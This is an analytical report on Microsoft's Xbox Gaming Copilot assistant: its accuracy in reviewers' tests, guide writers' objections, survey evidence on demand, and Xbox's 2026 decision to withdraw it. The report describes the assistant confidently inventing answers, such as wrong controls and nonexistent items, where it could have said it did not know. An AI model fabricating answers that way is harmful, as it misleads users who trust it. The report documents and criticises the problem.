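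| Windows Central | How to improve performance on this PC | General tips, such as updating drivers | Little help |

The wrong answers about controls are the most damaging, because a partly correct answer about which button to press is of little use, and the player will find out within seconds that it doesn't work. One would also expect the assistant to get the controls right for *Indiana Jones*, a well-known game from one of Microsoft's own publishing labels. The settings advice is more defensible. Gizmodo objected to 720p because the handheld could already run the game at about 40 frames per second at 1080p, but some players would accept a less sharp picture for smoother movement.

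The Hecate answer shows that the assistant could answer well when it found good material. Nvidia's G-Assist, answering the same question without a web search, recommended two items that do not exist in the game. Windows Central attributed Gaming Copilot's much better answer to its ability to pull information from websites.

In a later article on the same site, Windows Central's *A beefy Xbox Ally update from ASUS* (2026), Jez Corden reached a similar view after using the handheld for longer. He found the assistant decent for big games and easy questions, but for less popular games and finer details it often made things up instead of replying that it had no answer. A lack of relevant web pages would explain many of these made-up answers, but probably not the *Indiana Jones* mistakes, since plenty has been written about that game. The assistant may have picked up instructions for a different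 controller, or guessed.

These tests show that Gaming Copilot could be confidently wrong, but not how often, because the testers asked only seven questions, five of them about the same two games, and did not choose them at random. A fair test would put the same few hundred questions to the assistant and to an ordinary web search, but nobody appears to have published one.

Corden found Copilot's long greetings and over-familiar tone cute at first and then frustrating, since a person in the middle of a game usually wants a short answer. Gizmodo thought the "wise" voice sounded bored and the "heroic" one was just a British accent that made the false answers sound more authoritative. It also mocked Microsoft's demonstrations in *Final Fantasy XVI*. In one, the assistant told a player that the quest was down the stairs in front of them. In another, the player asked for directions to a blacksmith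 while looking at a map that already showed the shop.

On the Ally, people could also start the assistant by mistake. Holding down the Library button opened Gaming Copilot and turned on the microphone, and Corden had done this by accident more than once. ASUS fixed this in early 2026 with a software update that let owners assign other functions to the Gaming Copilot and push-to-talk controls. The problem was specific to the Ally, because phone users had to open a tab and PC users had to open a panel or set up their own shortcut.

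Gizmodo objected that even a correct answer can spoil a game. Its example is a chase in *Uncharted 4*, in which the player can drive down a hill by any of several routes and always ends up at the bottom. Stopping to ask an AI for the way would ruin the scene. But stopping to check a printed guide would ruin it just as much, and players can decide for themselves when they have been stuck for long enough. According to Kotaku, Microsoft argued to developers at GDC in March 2026 that help at the right moment makes players less likely to give up on a game.

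Microsoft generally answered complaints about accuracy by saying that the assistant was a beta. Xbox asked players to mark incorrect responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down and promised to keep improving the product. That was reasonable for a beta, but less so once Xbox had offered the assistant to adults almost everywhere. The phone version was probably just as inaccurate, since it also searched the web and had no picture of the game to correct its answers, but neither of these tests covered phones.

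### The guide writers' argument

Corden raised one more worry: if AI puts guide writers out of work, where will the AI get its information? Several games journalists had made the same argument, some of them before Gaming Copilot existed. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The assistant's answers about games depend on guides that people write.
2. Many of those people can afford to write guides only because visits to their pages bring in advertising money.
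3. A player who gets the answer from the assistant doesn't visit the page.
4. So the more people use the assistant, the fewer guides there will be for it to use.

Guide publishers offer good support for the premise about income. GamesHub's *Microsoft's Copilot AI will pinch game guides*, a response to the 2024 Minecraft demonstration, describes guides as consistently the most engaging articles on games websites, including its own, and reports that many sites rely on them to stay in business. Publishers like guides because demand is predictable, so a site that gets a game early can have them ready for the puzzles players will search for on release day. But some guide writers don't do it for money. GeekWire's article, whose author also writes guides, lists plain text files on GameFAQs and fan-run wikis alongside commercial guides. Some of the unpaid guides would survive a collapse in advertising,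 although the sites that host them still have running costs.

The first premise also holds for most questions about how to play, but not for everything the assistant did. Answering a question about a Game Pass renewal, for example, takes nothing from a guide writer. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI is now available in beta for Xbox Insiders* argued that an AI will never know a game as a human guide writer does. "Never" may be too strong, because AI is improving quickly, and an AI that could play a new game well might one day write a guide to it. Gaming Copilot couldn't do this because it needed somebody else to have played the game first.

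With the links that Xbox promised, a player could still visit the guide behind an answer. But GeekWire reported that the assistant gave its answers without attribution in the GDC demonstration, and few people would open a link in the middle of a boss fight. On the other hand, a site loses a visit to the assistant only if the player would otherwise have gone there, and some players would have asked a friend or tried again instead.

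It makes sense that Gaming Copilot would take visits from guide sites, but no published figures show how many it took from any site. GeekWire's warning applied only if the assistant became popular, which GeekWire doubted would happen.

### Google, licences and invented bosses

Kotaku raised the best objection to blaming Microsoft, which is that Google was already doing far more to destroy the income of people who publish online. Guide writers' own accounts support this. Tom's Guide published Lloyd Coombes's *I write about video games for a living* the day after Xbox announced the assistant in March 2025, before anyone could use it. In the article, Coombes blamed the loss of his job on Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GamesHub also complained that changes at Google had cut sites' traffic over the previous year.

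This greatly weakens the claim that Gaming Copilot in particular would put an end to game guides, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about fairness. Even if the assistant never took any visits away from a site, a writer could reasonably object to Microsoft building a product on their work without payment or credit.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem. Sonali Yadav ended Xbox's March 2026 talk by discussing the importance of content creators and the need to reward them, and said Xbox was "exploring" ways to license the material Gaming Copilot used. According to Kotaku, she did not say how a licence would work or how much Xbox would pay. Xbox would have had to decide whether to pay for each answer or for access to a whole site, and whether to pay the publisher or the writer. Wikis would be especially hard to license, since a single page may have hundreds of unpaid authors. Sharma announced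 the assistant's withdrawal less than two months after the talk, and Xbox does not seem to have published any licensing terms.

GeekWire suggested that Microsoft instead commission a few dozen freelancers to write guides to the roughly 7,200 games in Xbox's history, at a cost that would be tiny next to its spending on AI. Microsoft could probably afford this, but the number of writers seems too small. With 36 writers, each would have 200 games to cover, which would take about four years at a week per game, and many games change with every update. A smaller library of guides to the most popular games would be much more practical, but it would leave the assistant weakest on obscure games, where Corden had found it inventing answers.

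Commissioned guides would have another advantage, because an assistant that searches the open web can pick up hoaxes. GeekWire recalled that in about 2023, players of *World of Warcraft* and *Destiny* filled Reddit with excited posts about a nonexistent boss called Glorbo to fool websites that automatically copy from forums. At least one site published an article about him. GeekWire predicted that trolls would do the same to Gaming Copilot within days of its release. When GeekWire made this prediction, the assistant had already been publicly available on PCs for six months, yet the article gives no example of such an attack, so the prediction may have been too pessimistic about the timing.

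The guide writers' objection applied to every version of the assistant, because each version drew on the web. A console release would have made the objection more serious by offering the assistant to people who had never installed the phone app or opened Game Bar.

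## Whether players wanted an AI assistant

Complaints from reviewers and guide writers don't show whether players wanted Gaming Copilot, because a product can annoy both groups and still have millions of happy users. The most useful evidence would be how many people used it and how many kept using it, but Xbox seems never to have published either number. People have still argued about demand, often using evidence that measures something else.

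### Four meanings of demand

People use the word "demand" for at least four different things:

- *Trying* a feature means using it at least once.
- *Returning* to it means still using it after the novelty has worn off.
- *Wanting it on a particular device* means choosing to have it there, for example on a console.
- *Approving of AI in games* means thinking that game companies should use it.

A player can use an AI assistant without wanting one, approving of AI in games, or wanting it in every form. An Ally owner who opened the assistant by holding down the wrong button has, in a sense, tried it without wanting it. Someone might ask an AI for help with a boss every week and still believe that AI is ruining games. A player who likes typing questions into a phone may not want a synthetic voice talking over the television.

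Some people who work in the games industry use AI without approving of it. In a survey of more than 2,300 of them, GDC (2026) found that 36% used generative AI (AI that produces new text, pictures, sound or code) at work, while 52% thought it was harming the industry. These two groups may not have overlapped, but when GDC ran the survey again later in the year, a small group of respondents said they had to use AI tools at work even though they didn't want to, according to GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*.

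### The usage figures from GDC

The only usage figures Xbox is known to have released come from its talk at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026. Kotaku reported that game help made up 30% of the assistant's use in early testing, finding games to play made up 25%, and talking to it for fun made up 19%.

Those figures add up to 74%, and Kotaku did not account for the other 26%. Some of it was probably questions about accounts, and some may have been questions about hardware or sessions that people started by accident. The speakers may have explained the remainder and Kotaku may have left it out. Help of one kind or another would come to 56% of use if the remainder was all help with settings and controls, but if it was all accidents, a quarter of the recorded use involved no demand for the assistant.

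It is also unclear whether Xbox measured usage in conversations, messages or minutes, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose one player asks a single question about a boss, while another sends nine messages of casual chat in one conversation. Casual chat then makes up half of the conversations but 90% of the messages.

The bigger problem is that shares reveal nothing about size. Here is an invented example, in which every user makes ten requests a month in the proportions Xbox gave:

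| Type of request | Share | Requests with 1,000 users | Requests with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game help | 30% | 3,000 | 30 million |
| Finding games | 25% | 2,500 | 25 million |
| Casual talk | 19% | 1,900 | 19 million |
| Unexplained | 26% | 2,600 | 26 million |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 100 million |

The percentages Xbox presented don't show how many people used the assistant or whether they returned. Xbox could have presented the same percentages with a thousand users, which would be a failure, or with ten million, which would be a success. Ten thousand requests could come from 10,000 people who each asked one question, or from 100 people who each asked 100.

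The figures do give some idea of how people used the assistant. Game help was the most common purpose Kotaku listed, but 30% seems low for a product Xbox had promoted mainly as a way to get unstuck. Kotaku was most surprised by the amount of casual talk, at 19%. This is less surprising in data from early testing, because many people start with a new chatbot by saying hello or trying to get a silly answer out of it. Much of the casual talk was therefore probably people trying the assistant out, though some may have come back for the company, since Xbox advertised it as a "sidekick".

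Early testers are also unusual because they volunteered to use unfinished software. None of them had the assistant on a console. Kotaku did not report which versions the data came from, so the mix of questions could reflect use on phones, PCs, or both.

Microsoft did not announce how many people used Gaming Copilot, which hints that the number was modest. The company does publish favorable user counts. In February 2026 it released a message from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that put the audience of its whole gaming business at more than 500 million people a month. If just 1% of them had used Gaming Copilot, that would have been 5 million people, a number most companies would gladly announce. However, many of the 500 million presumably play Microsoft's games on other companies' devices and had no easy way to use the assistant. Companies also often keep quiet about how many people use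 a beta, so the lack of an announcement is only a hint.

In the absence of data, journalists have offered impressions. Windows Central's *Xbox ends Copilot on console* reported that Copilot had "struggled to gain traction despite heavy investment", unlike ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This may be true, but the article gave no figure. It was also describing Microsoft's Copilot in general, and a player who ignores Copilot in Windows might still want help beating a boss in a game.

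One small piece of evidence suggests that players did want the assistant. Sonali Yadav, who managed the product and presumably knew how many people used it, promised the console version in the same talk as the usage shares. The usage numbers can't have looked hopeless to her, although product managers tend to be optimistic about their own products.

### "Our console players aren't excited"

In her June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Sharma said that "our console players aren't excited about that experience in their console". This is Xbox's most direct public statement about demand, and the coverage treated it as the explanation for the cancellation. Video Games Chronicle's *'Our console players aren't excited about that'* quotes her answer at length, and she cites no survey, test or usage figure in the part quoted.

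Xbox never released the console version, so the public could not have tried it on a console. Her claim must therefore be about whether players wanted the assistant on a particular device. A company can investigate that before a release by asking people or letting them try a prototype. Xbox may well have done so with its Insiders, but it has not published any such research.

She may instead have been thinking of how console players used the phone version. Xbox knows which accounts play on a console and could probably see which of them had opened the assistant in the app. But low use on phones would be poor evidence of low demand on consoles. If having to pick up a phone kept people away, as Thurrott had expected, a console version would have removed that obstacle.

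Or she may have been going by public opinion. Game Informer's *Microsoft Copilot will no longer come to consoles, says Xbox CEO* (2026) described the response to her announcement as positive, and attributed this partly to earlier worries about her AI background. This is evidence that people who care enough about Xbox to react to a post by its chief executive disapprove of AI, but some regular users of the assistant may never have seen the post. Still, if large numbers of players had come to depend on Gaming Copilot, the response would probably have been more mixed, so the reaction is weak evidence that few people were returning to the assistant.

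"Excited" is also an odd standard, because players use features that don't excite them, such as the menu for deleting old games when a drive is full. Sharma offered a better test in the same interview when she said that AI in gaming has to be "solving a problem". Getting stuck is a real problem, and millions of people search for guides because of it. Those searches usually work, so an assistant has to be noticeably quicker or better than the guides to be worth having. A console player with no keyboard might find it quicker, but Xbox cancelled the console version before anyone outside the company could try it.

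Her statement is quite believable as a description of enthusiasm, but no public evidence supports it as a prediction of how many people would have used the assistant on a console.

### What players told surveys about AI

Two recent surveys of players' views on AI in games seem almost contradictory. Quantic Foundry (2025), a research company that studies why people play games, found overwhelming hostility. GameDiscoverCo's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* (2026) found much more tolerance among users of Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games. GDC's two surveys covered people who work in the games industry.

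| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantic Foundry, October to December 2025 | 1,799 players | The use of generative AI in video games | 85% negative |
| GameDiscoverCo, June to July 2026 | About 3,800 Steam players | Buying games that disclose the use of AI | 31% negative, 26% neutral, 43% fine with it |
| GDC, November to December 2025 | More than 2,300 industry professionals | The effect of generative AI on the industry | 52% negative, 7% positive |
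| GDC, published November 2026 | More than 2,600 industry professionals | The effect of generative AI on the industry | 55% negative, 35% mixed, 8% positive |

All four results measure approval rather than whether people would use a game assistant. The surveys of players were mostly about how studios make games.

Even so, 63% of Quantic Foundry's respondents chose the most negative answer available. For comparison, players are known for disliking games based on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and 79% of the people the company surveyed in 2024 viewed them negatively. Hostility to AI in games also seems to be growing. In 2024, 46% were negative about "AI-generated quests/dialogue". When the company asked again in 2025, the figures were 77% and 83%.

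The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. They had come to the company's website to take a quiz about their gaming motivations, and agreed to answer more questions after reading their results. Some reports greatly overstated the survey's size. Sarnowski (2026), in *The Numbers Are In*, gave the number of respondents as 1.75 million, which is how many people have ever taken the quiz and nearly a thousand times the actual 1,799. The actual number is large enough for most purposes, since a random sample of that size would put the 85% within about two points of the right answer, but a larger sample wouldn't correct for who chose to take part.

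Survey respondents disliked generative AI most when studios used it for art, music, stories and dialogue. They were least hostile to dynamic difficulty adjustment, which makes a game easier or harder depending on how well the player is doing. Even so, half were negative about it, while 26% were positive and 24% neutral. Of the uses in the survey, it is probably the closest to Gaming Copilot, because it also helps players who are stuck without changing the story or artwork.

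Quantic Foundry even suggested a use of AI that sounds a lot like Gaming Copilot. One of its researchers was looking forward to *Europa Universalis V*, a complicated strategy game, but was wary of learning its rules. The company wondered whether the game could ask which similar games a person already knew and then write a short guide that explained the new rules by comparison. It thought players might find this more palatable. At least one reader objected in a comment that a tutorial is part of the game and needs as much craft as the rest of it. That objection is weaker against an assistant that runs outside the game, because players can still use the studio's own tutorial.

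Only 3% of players aged 13 to 17 were positive about generative AI in games, compared with 7% of those aged 18 to 24 and 22% of those aged 45 and over. Gaming Copilot was open only to adults, so the overall figure probably overstates hostility among the people who could use it, though it can't be by much, given how few young adults were positive.

Players who care about levelling up and finding better equipment were also slightly more positive about AI. One would expect these players to ask an assistant for the best upgrades. But the correlation was only 0.15, so this motivation accounts for about 2% of the differences in attitude, too little for Xbox to have built a market on.

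GameDiscoverCo asked a narrower question, about people's "view on buying Steam games that have any kind of 'we used AI' disclosure", according to Gamereactor's *Only 8% of Steam users say they wouldn't buy a game*. Valve requires studios to include such a notice on a game's page if they used AI in certain ways. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* reports that 23.4% had no problem at all with buying such games, 19.6% were fine with it, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% were "not super keen", and 8.1% would never buy one.

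In the first survey 85% were negative, compared with 31% in the second. Part of the gap must come from the questions, because a person can dislike the use of AI in games and still buy a good game that contains some. The samples differed as well. GameDiscoverCo found its respondents through giveaways and warned that they were "more committed than normal". It isn't possible to tell how much of the gap each difference explains. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) called PC gamers "obstinately hostile" to AI in February, which fits the first survey much better than the second.

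The two surveys do agree on one point relevant to Gaming Copilot. Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games*, a summary of the GameDiscoverCo results, reports that players conditionally accept AI for technical or repetitive tasks but strongly resist using it to replace human creativity. A game assistant doesn't create any of the game, so players should on average mind it less than AI-generated artwork. Some would still object on behalf of the people who write guides.

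Neither survey reported separate results for Xbox console players, the group Sharma was talking about. Steam's customers play on PCs, where she left the assistant in place.

Surveys may also be a poor guide to what people do with AI. In October 2026, *Xbox boss Asha Sharma reveals new division* (Law, 2026) described people using AI to combine existing games. In the most popular combination, Steve from *Minecraft* fought the bosses of *Elden Ring*. Law gave no figure for how many people were doing this, and they may mostly belong to the minority who already like AI. But some players took up this use of AI in games without any company persuading them to.

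### What the industry's workers thought

The 52% figure from GDC's first survey of 2026 reflects the views of developers, marketers, executives, investors and others who work in games, not players. They were asked about harm to their industry, and many had personal reasons to worry, since 28% had lost a job in the previous two years. Generative AI imitates the work of the two most negative groups, visual and technical artists (64%) and people in game design and writing (63%).

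GDC presented the 52% as a steep rise from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before. The rise is probably real, but its size is doubtful. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views* reported that GDC had changed the survey so much that it avoided year-on-year comparisons. For the new version, GDC surveyed marketers and investors as well as developers, and asked different people different questions.

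A newer edition came out in November. Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, explains that two editions appeared in 2026 because GDC moved the report from the start of the year to near the end. The share of respondents with a negative view was 55%, but a three-point change doesn't mean much because the respondents were volunteers.

The November report also contains the only comment in these surveys that comes close to addressing Gaming Copilot. According to the passage quoted by GamesRadar+, there was "wider condemnation of using generative AI for player-facing features". Those features include assistants that talk to players, but also AI-written dialogue and AI-drawn characters, and the passage doesn't separate them or give a percentage. If developers disliked assistants, that would have been awkward for Xbox, which needs studios to make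 games for its consoles, but it would not show that players disliked them.

### Rival assistants

There is very little evidence about how well other companies' assistants have done, so it is hard to judge whether Gaming Copilot's trouble came from a fault in the product or a weakness in the whole idea.

Google introduced Play Games Sidekick in 2025. Outlook Respawn described it as a tool that uses Google's Gemini models to help players in real time. Google does not appear to have published how many people use it. Any figure would be hard to compare with Xbox's, because Sidekick is part of Google's service for Android games, and people playing those games are often already holding their phones.

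Nvidia's G-Assist was also publicly available when Windows Central compared it with Gaming Copilot. Nvidia doesn't seem to have released usage figures for it either. If usage was low, the cause could be the need for an Nvidia graphics card, the invented answers or a lack of interest. The status of Sidekick and G-Assist in late 2026 is also unconfirmed.

Sony's "ghost player" provides no evidence of whether players want an AI assistant, because nobody has been able to try it. Outlook Respawn dated Sony's work on an assistant for the PlayStation 5 to late 2024, but a patent filing only shows that a company thought an idea was worth protecting, and large companies file patents for many things they never make.

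That four large companies worked on the same idea shows that they expected demand. Microsoft expected it too, until May 2026.

The popularity of written guides is better evidence that players want help with games in general. They would probably have some use for an assistant, but little for Copilot, which received no image of the game on phones, could get the controls wrong, and competed with free guides that players already knew how to find. Some players may also have been asking ChatGPT or Gemini the same questions on the same phone, which would show demand for an AI game assistant other than Microsoft's. Nobody seems to have measured that demand.

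## The reasons given for dropping it

The only reason Sharma gave for dropping Copilot in her post of 5 May was that it didn't align with "where we're headed". She said a little more in a Bloomberg interview a month later, and a senior colleague and several journalists have offered their own explanations. Testing any of these explanations requires knowing where Xbox was headed at the time.

### Where Xbox was headed in May 2026

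On 20 February, Sharma made three commitments in a message to staff that Microsoft published: great games, "the return of Xbox" and the "future of play". The return of Xbox meant renewed attention to the people who had been buying its consoles for 25 years. She discussed AI under the future of play, where she wrote the line about "soulless AI slop" and promised not to "chase short-term efficiency". She added that games would always be art "crafted by humans".

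These promises are mostly about how studios make games. An assistant that tells a player how to beat a boss is not slop in that sense, so Sharma could have kept Gaming Copilot without breaking her word. Five days after she started, PocketGamer.biz reported that the new leadership insisted it had no top-down directive from Microsoft to promote AI.

Her early decisions included ending the "This is an Xbox" campaign in March, PC Gamer reported. In April she cut the monthly price of Game Pass Ultimate, the most expensive version of the subscription, from $29.99 to $22.99, and the PC version from $16.49 to $13.99, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). In exchange, new *Call of Duty* games would no longer join Game Pass on the day of release.

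On 23 April, Sharma and Matt Booty, Xbox's chief content officer, sent staff a longer plan, which Xbox (2026) also published on its website. In it, they dropped the name Microsoft Gaming. They admitted that "players are frustrated" and listed the reasons: new console features were arriving less often, Xbox was weak on PCs, prices were hard to keep up with, and search, discovery and social features felt fragmented. They said Xbox would become "affordable, personal, and open" and would judge itself by daily active players (the number of people who play on a given day). One of its ten working principles would be "Core before more".

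In May 2026, "where we're headed" referred to a plan to get more people playing every day by lowering prices and fixing basic features before adding new ones, with the console as the foundation. On AI, Sharma and Booty wrote only that they would "reevaluate" their approach, as they would with exclusive games and the timing of releases. Twelve days later, Sharma announced the end of Copilot on phones and consoles.

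A reader of the April plan could not have predicted that. "Core before more" was a reason to drop an unfinished chatbot, but "personal" was a reason to keep it, since Sharma and Booty said the word partly meant helping players find games they would love. A quarter of Gaming Copilot's use in early testing was for finding games.

### Xbox's finances

Xbox was also losing revenue. Six days before Sharma's post, Microsoft published its results for January to March 2026.

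| Measure | January to March 2026, against a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Gaming revenue | $5.3 billion, down from $5.7 billion |
| Xbox hardware revenue | Down 33% |
| Xbox content and services revenue | Down 5% |
| Monthly Xbox users and hours of game streaming | Both at record levels |

Microsoft put the total fall at $380 million, or 7%. It attributed the hardware decline to lower console sales. It said content and services, which include games and subscriptions, fell because the comparison was with a strong year for its own games. Revenue had also fallen in the previous quarter, which included the holidays, by 9% to $5.96 billion, GeekWire reported. Sharma could hardly have caused these declines, because she took over halfway through the January to March quarter.

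However, Microsoft also reported that gaming's gross margin, the money left after the direct costs of what it sells, had grown. This can happen when revenue falls because consoles are expensive to make, so selling fewer of them also reduces costs. Xbox's business was shrinking, but these figures don't show that it had run out of money.

### The memo and appointments of 5 May

CNBC first reported the management changes on 5 May, based on an internal memo by Sharma. Kotaku published the beginning and end of the memo, which it received from Xbox's press office. Sharma wrote that it was "too hard to ship impact quickly", that Xbox spent too much time looking inward, and that it lacked "the capability we need in some key areas". The published passages don't mention Copilot, which Sharma addressed in her public post.

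| Person | Previous job | Change on 5 May |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Palmer | Product, CoreAI | Joins to work on engineering and developer tools |
| Tim Allen | Design, CoreAI | Joins as head of design |
| Jonathan McKay | Growth, CoreAI | Joins as head of growth |
| Evan Chaki | General manager, CoreAI | Joins to run a team that simplifies development |
| David Schloss | Growth, Instacart | Joins to run subscriptions and cloud gaming |
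| Jason Ronald | Devices, Xbox | Takes charge of Project Helix and the platform |
| Jason Beaumont | Player experience, Xbox | Leads product, and engineering for the time being |
| Fatima Kardar | Gaming AI, Xbox | Keeps that job and also heads a new Personalization group |
| Jenn Creegan | Strategy, Xbox | Takes over the media business |
| Kevin Gammill | Gaming ecosystem, Xbox | Leaves |
| Roanne Sones | Devices, Xbox | Takes leave after the summer, then becomes an adviser |

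Four of the five newcomers came from Sharma's old AI group, and the fifth from Instacart, the grocery delivery company where she had been chief operating officer. McKay, whom Xbox hired on the day it dropped Copilot on mobile and consoles, had also spent a year at OpenAI working on the growth of ChatGPT.

Windows Central's *We need to evolve* argued that the hires only look AI-oriented and that their real expertise is in platforms and developer tools. That matches the jobs Sharma gave them. The departures probably had little to do with Copilot. Windows Central's sources said Sones had planned to step down before Sharma arrived, and no report connects Gammill's exit to the assistant.

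### Four explanations

Explanations for the decision fall into four groups, and only some of them come from people who took part in it.

| Explanation | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fit: the assistant didn't reduce friction or solve a problem | Sharma, in May and June | Stated |
| Quality: the assistant wasn't good enough | Jacob Andreou, head of Copilot | Stated, then deleted |
| Capacity: Xbox needed its money and staff for other work | Hints from Sharma, guesses by journalists | Mostly inferred |
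| Trust: cutting an AI feature would reassure players | Nobody at Microsoft | Inferred |

They are compatible with one another, and a chief executive can easily have four reasons for one decision.

### Fit

This is Sharma's own explanation. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Xbox wants to remove friction, which is anything that makes playing or developing games harder than it needs to be.
2. Gaming Copilot did not remove enough friction to be worth having.
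3. Xbox should retire features that don't help with this.

Sharma mentioned friction in her post just before she turned to Copilot. According to VGC, she said her later test of "solving a problem" came from her February commitment on the future of play, which she recalled as a promise to be "really thoughtful about how we ship AI". Those words don't appear in the February message, but they summarize it fairly.

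The claim that the assistant didn't remove enough friction is weak, because Xbox had argued the opposite to developers at GDC in March, and being stuck is clearly a form of friction. Less than two months later, Sharma announced that the product didn't fit. Xbox has published no research from the intervening weeks that would explain the change in position.

The March talk may have been a sales pitch about what good help can do, and the released assistant may not have provided that help. Or the new management may have accepted that the problem was real but thought other problems were more urgent. The second explanation seems more likely, because so much of the April plan concerns ordinary things like search and pricing.

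Sharma's case is stronger when it comes to developers. According to the April plan, they had asked for better tools, better insights and help with growth, but Gaming Copilot was a feature for players.

Kardar's new job includes a group that works on search and discovery, which she gained on the day Sharma cut back the assistant. Xbox evidently still wanted to help players find games, but it seems to have lost faith in a chatbot as the way to do it.

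The PC version is harder to reconcile with Sharma's explanation. She and Booty had written that Windows had more players than consoles and was increasingly where competition was fiercest, so a feature that didn't fit Xbox's direction should have been just as unwelcome there. Her remarks in June were only about console players, so they explain the console cancellation but not why Xbox would withdraw the assistant from phones and leave it on PCs.

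### Quality

Soon after taking charge of Copilot, Andreou wrote a post about places where it "doesn't live up to its promise". The post was deleted, but Windows Latest preserved it. He was replying to Sharma's announcement, so those places presumably included the Xbox app and the console.

He was in a good position to know, and his remark fits what reviewers found. But "promise" is vague. He could have meant wrong answers, missing features such as the proactive coaching, or disappointing use, and the deletion doesn't show which he meant.

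Bad answers seem unlikely to have been the main reason. Reviewers found mistakes in the assistant's answers on the ROG Xbox Ally, but Sharma announced nothing about that version. The phone version may well have been worse, but Xbox still had time to improve the console version, which was unfinished.

Companies also usually respond to a poor beta by improving it. Xbox had just brought in four people from Microsoft's AI platform group, whose expertise could have helped. Poor quality therefore explains the decision only if Xbox also thought fixing the assistant wasn't worth the effort.

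### Capacity

That leads to the argument from limited resources:

1. Xbox was short of money, engineers or management attention.
2. Gaming Copilot used a meaningful amount of them.
3. Xbox had better uses for them.

Sharma came close to saying this in June, when she began her answer about Copilot by describing her job as deciding "where we invest, what we prioritize, and how we operate". She didn't say the assistant was expensive. Pure Xbox's *Asha Sharma On Ditching CoPilot For Xbox* (2026) guessed it would have needed "significant investment", but gave no figure.

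The assistant's running cost is not publicly known, nor is whether Xbox or another part of Microsoft paid for its computing. The cost of producing answers appears to have been small relative to Xbox's revenue. At a hypothetical one cent per answer, the assistant would have had to give 5.3 billion answers in a quarter, or nearly 60 million a day, to cost $53 million, which is one percent of Xbox's $5.3 billion quarterly revenue. Even at ten cents per answer, it would have needed to give nearly 6 million a day, and Microsoft would probably have publicized use on that scale.

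Engineers' time is a more plausible constraint. Sharma complained in the 5 May memo about how hard it was to release things quickly. PocketGamer.biz's *Xbox outlines platform overhaul in internal strategy memo* reports that in a later memo she and Booty described Xbox's systems as overly complex, with hundreds of dependencies and a heavy reliance on outside vendors. Engineers would have had to connect a console assistant to those systems, then test and maintain it.

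The appointments also support this. Sharma gave Chaki a whole team to simplify development, and Beaumont had to run engineering on an interim basis while leading product, both signs that the division was struggling to ship work. However, nobody has reported how many people worked on Gaming Copilot, and if it was a dozen, cancelling it freed very little staff time.

Palumbo's *Xbox CEO Outlines Exclusivity Conundrum* reports that Sharma told Bloomberg in June that Xbox had shipped more in the past 100 days than in the past year. About 70 of those days came before Xbox announced it was dropping Copilot, so this is not evidence that the decision sped up its work.

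### Trust

Many people distrusted Sharma because of her background. Seamus Blackley, a co-creator of the original Xbox, thought Microsoft was quietly closing businesses outside AI. In GamesBeat's *What an Xbox founder thinks of the new Xbox CEO*, he predicted that she would act as a "palliative care doctor" for the brand. Palumbo wrote that until Sharma shut down Gaming Copilot, fans had worried she would commit fully to AI.

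The appointments could have revived that worry. On the same day, Rasidi (2026), in *Xbox's New CEO Wants to Reconnect With the 'Community'*, contrasted Sharma's talk of community with her decision to hire more CoreAI leaders, and was suspicious of the team meant to end "repetitive work". Sharma announced the hires and the end of Copilot in the same post, so readers alarmed by the AI executives also learned that Xbox was dropping an AI feature.

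Gaining goodwill from players by cutting the assistant doesn't show that she did it for that reason, since executives often benefit from decisions they made for other reasons. The timing doesn't show it either, because a day of reorganisation is a natural time to announce which projects are ending.

Her later conduct also suggests that she wasn't only seeking popularity. Asked about Copilot in June, she volunteered that she "absolutely" believed in AI and praised its use in graphics. Someone who mainly wanted credit from AI's critics would not have gone on to praise AI, and would probably have cancelled the PC version too.

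A less cynical version of the explanation is more convincing. Sharma had promised to get closer to players, and removing something they disliked is one way to do that. On the 29 April earnings call, Nadella described the work needed to "win back fans" of Windows, Xbox and other consumer products (Microsoft, 2026). If that was the plan, regaining players' goodwill was part of where Xbox was headed, and the explanation based on trust is largely the same as Sharma's own.

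### Who decided

Sharma told Bloomberg that the decision was hers, and that Nadella had given her "latitude" to do what was best for players.

The line that Nadella "was cool with that" was probably the interviewer's question, not part of her answer. Parreno printed it as part of her answer, but in VGC's account the interviewer asks at that point whether Nadella was okay with the decision. This matters because "latitude" is a weaker claim, as a manager can give someone the freedom to decide and still dislike the result.

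Nadella doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the cancellation. Pure Xbox took Sharma's answer as a hint that Nadella didn't much like the decision, and Kotaku noted that he had previously called Microsoft a Copilot company. But six days before the announcement, he had told investors that the consumer business would concentrate on fundamentals, quality and core users. Dropping an unfinished assistant fits those priorities, and Microsoft was also removing Copilot buttons from some Windows apps around the same time.

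In his deleted post, Andreou thanked Sharma for her "partnership" on the matter. The Copilot team may have helped to plan the withdrawal, or he may just have been polite. Either way, Sharma probably did make the decision, with the knowledge of colleagues who could have objected. Parreno concluded that Xbox has true independence, but that is a lot to infer from one decision that Sharma's boss, as far as anyone knows, didn't try to block.

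### The July cuts and the October growth claim

On 6 July, Sharma announced the largest restructuring in Xbox's history. Herrera (2026) reported that it would affect about 3,200 employees, or one in five, half of them immediately. According to Axios' *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts* (2026), Xbox would also part with four game studios and review its options for a fifth. Sharma told staff that the business was "not healthy".

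The cuts make it more believable that Xbox was short of resources in May, but they don't show that Gaming Copilot was using many of them or that players were better off without it. A company in trouble can cancel the wrong things, and some Xbox staff presumably thought in July that Xbox had done so.

In October, Sharma told a staff meeting that Xbox had "started to return to growth" and that positive sentiment had risen 30% in a year, according to a transcript by Windows Central's sources that Gilbert (2026) reported in *'We've Started To Return To Growth'*. VGC's *Xbox has 'started to return to growth' in first-party* (2026) specifies that she was referring to first-party, meaning Microsoft's own games, after an "all-time low".

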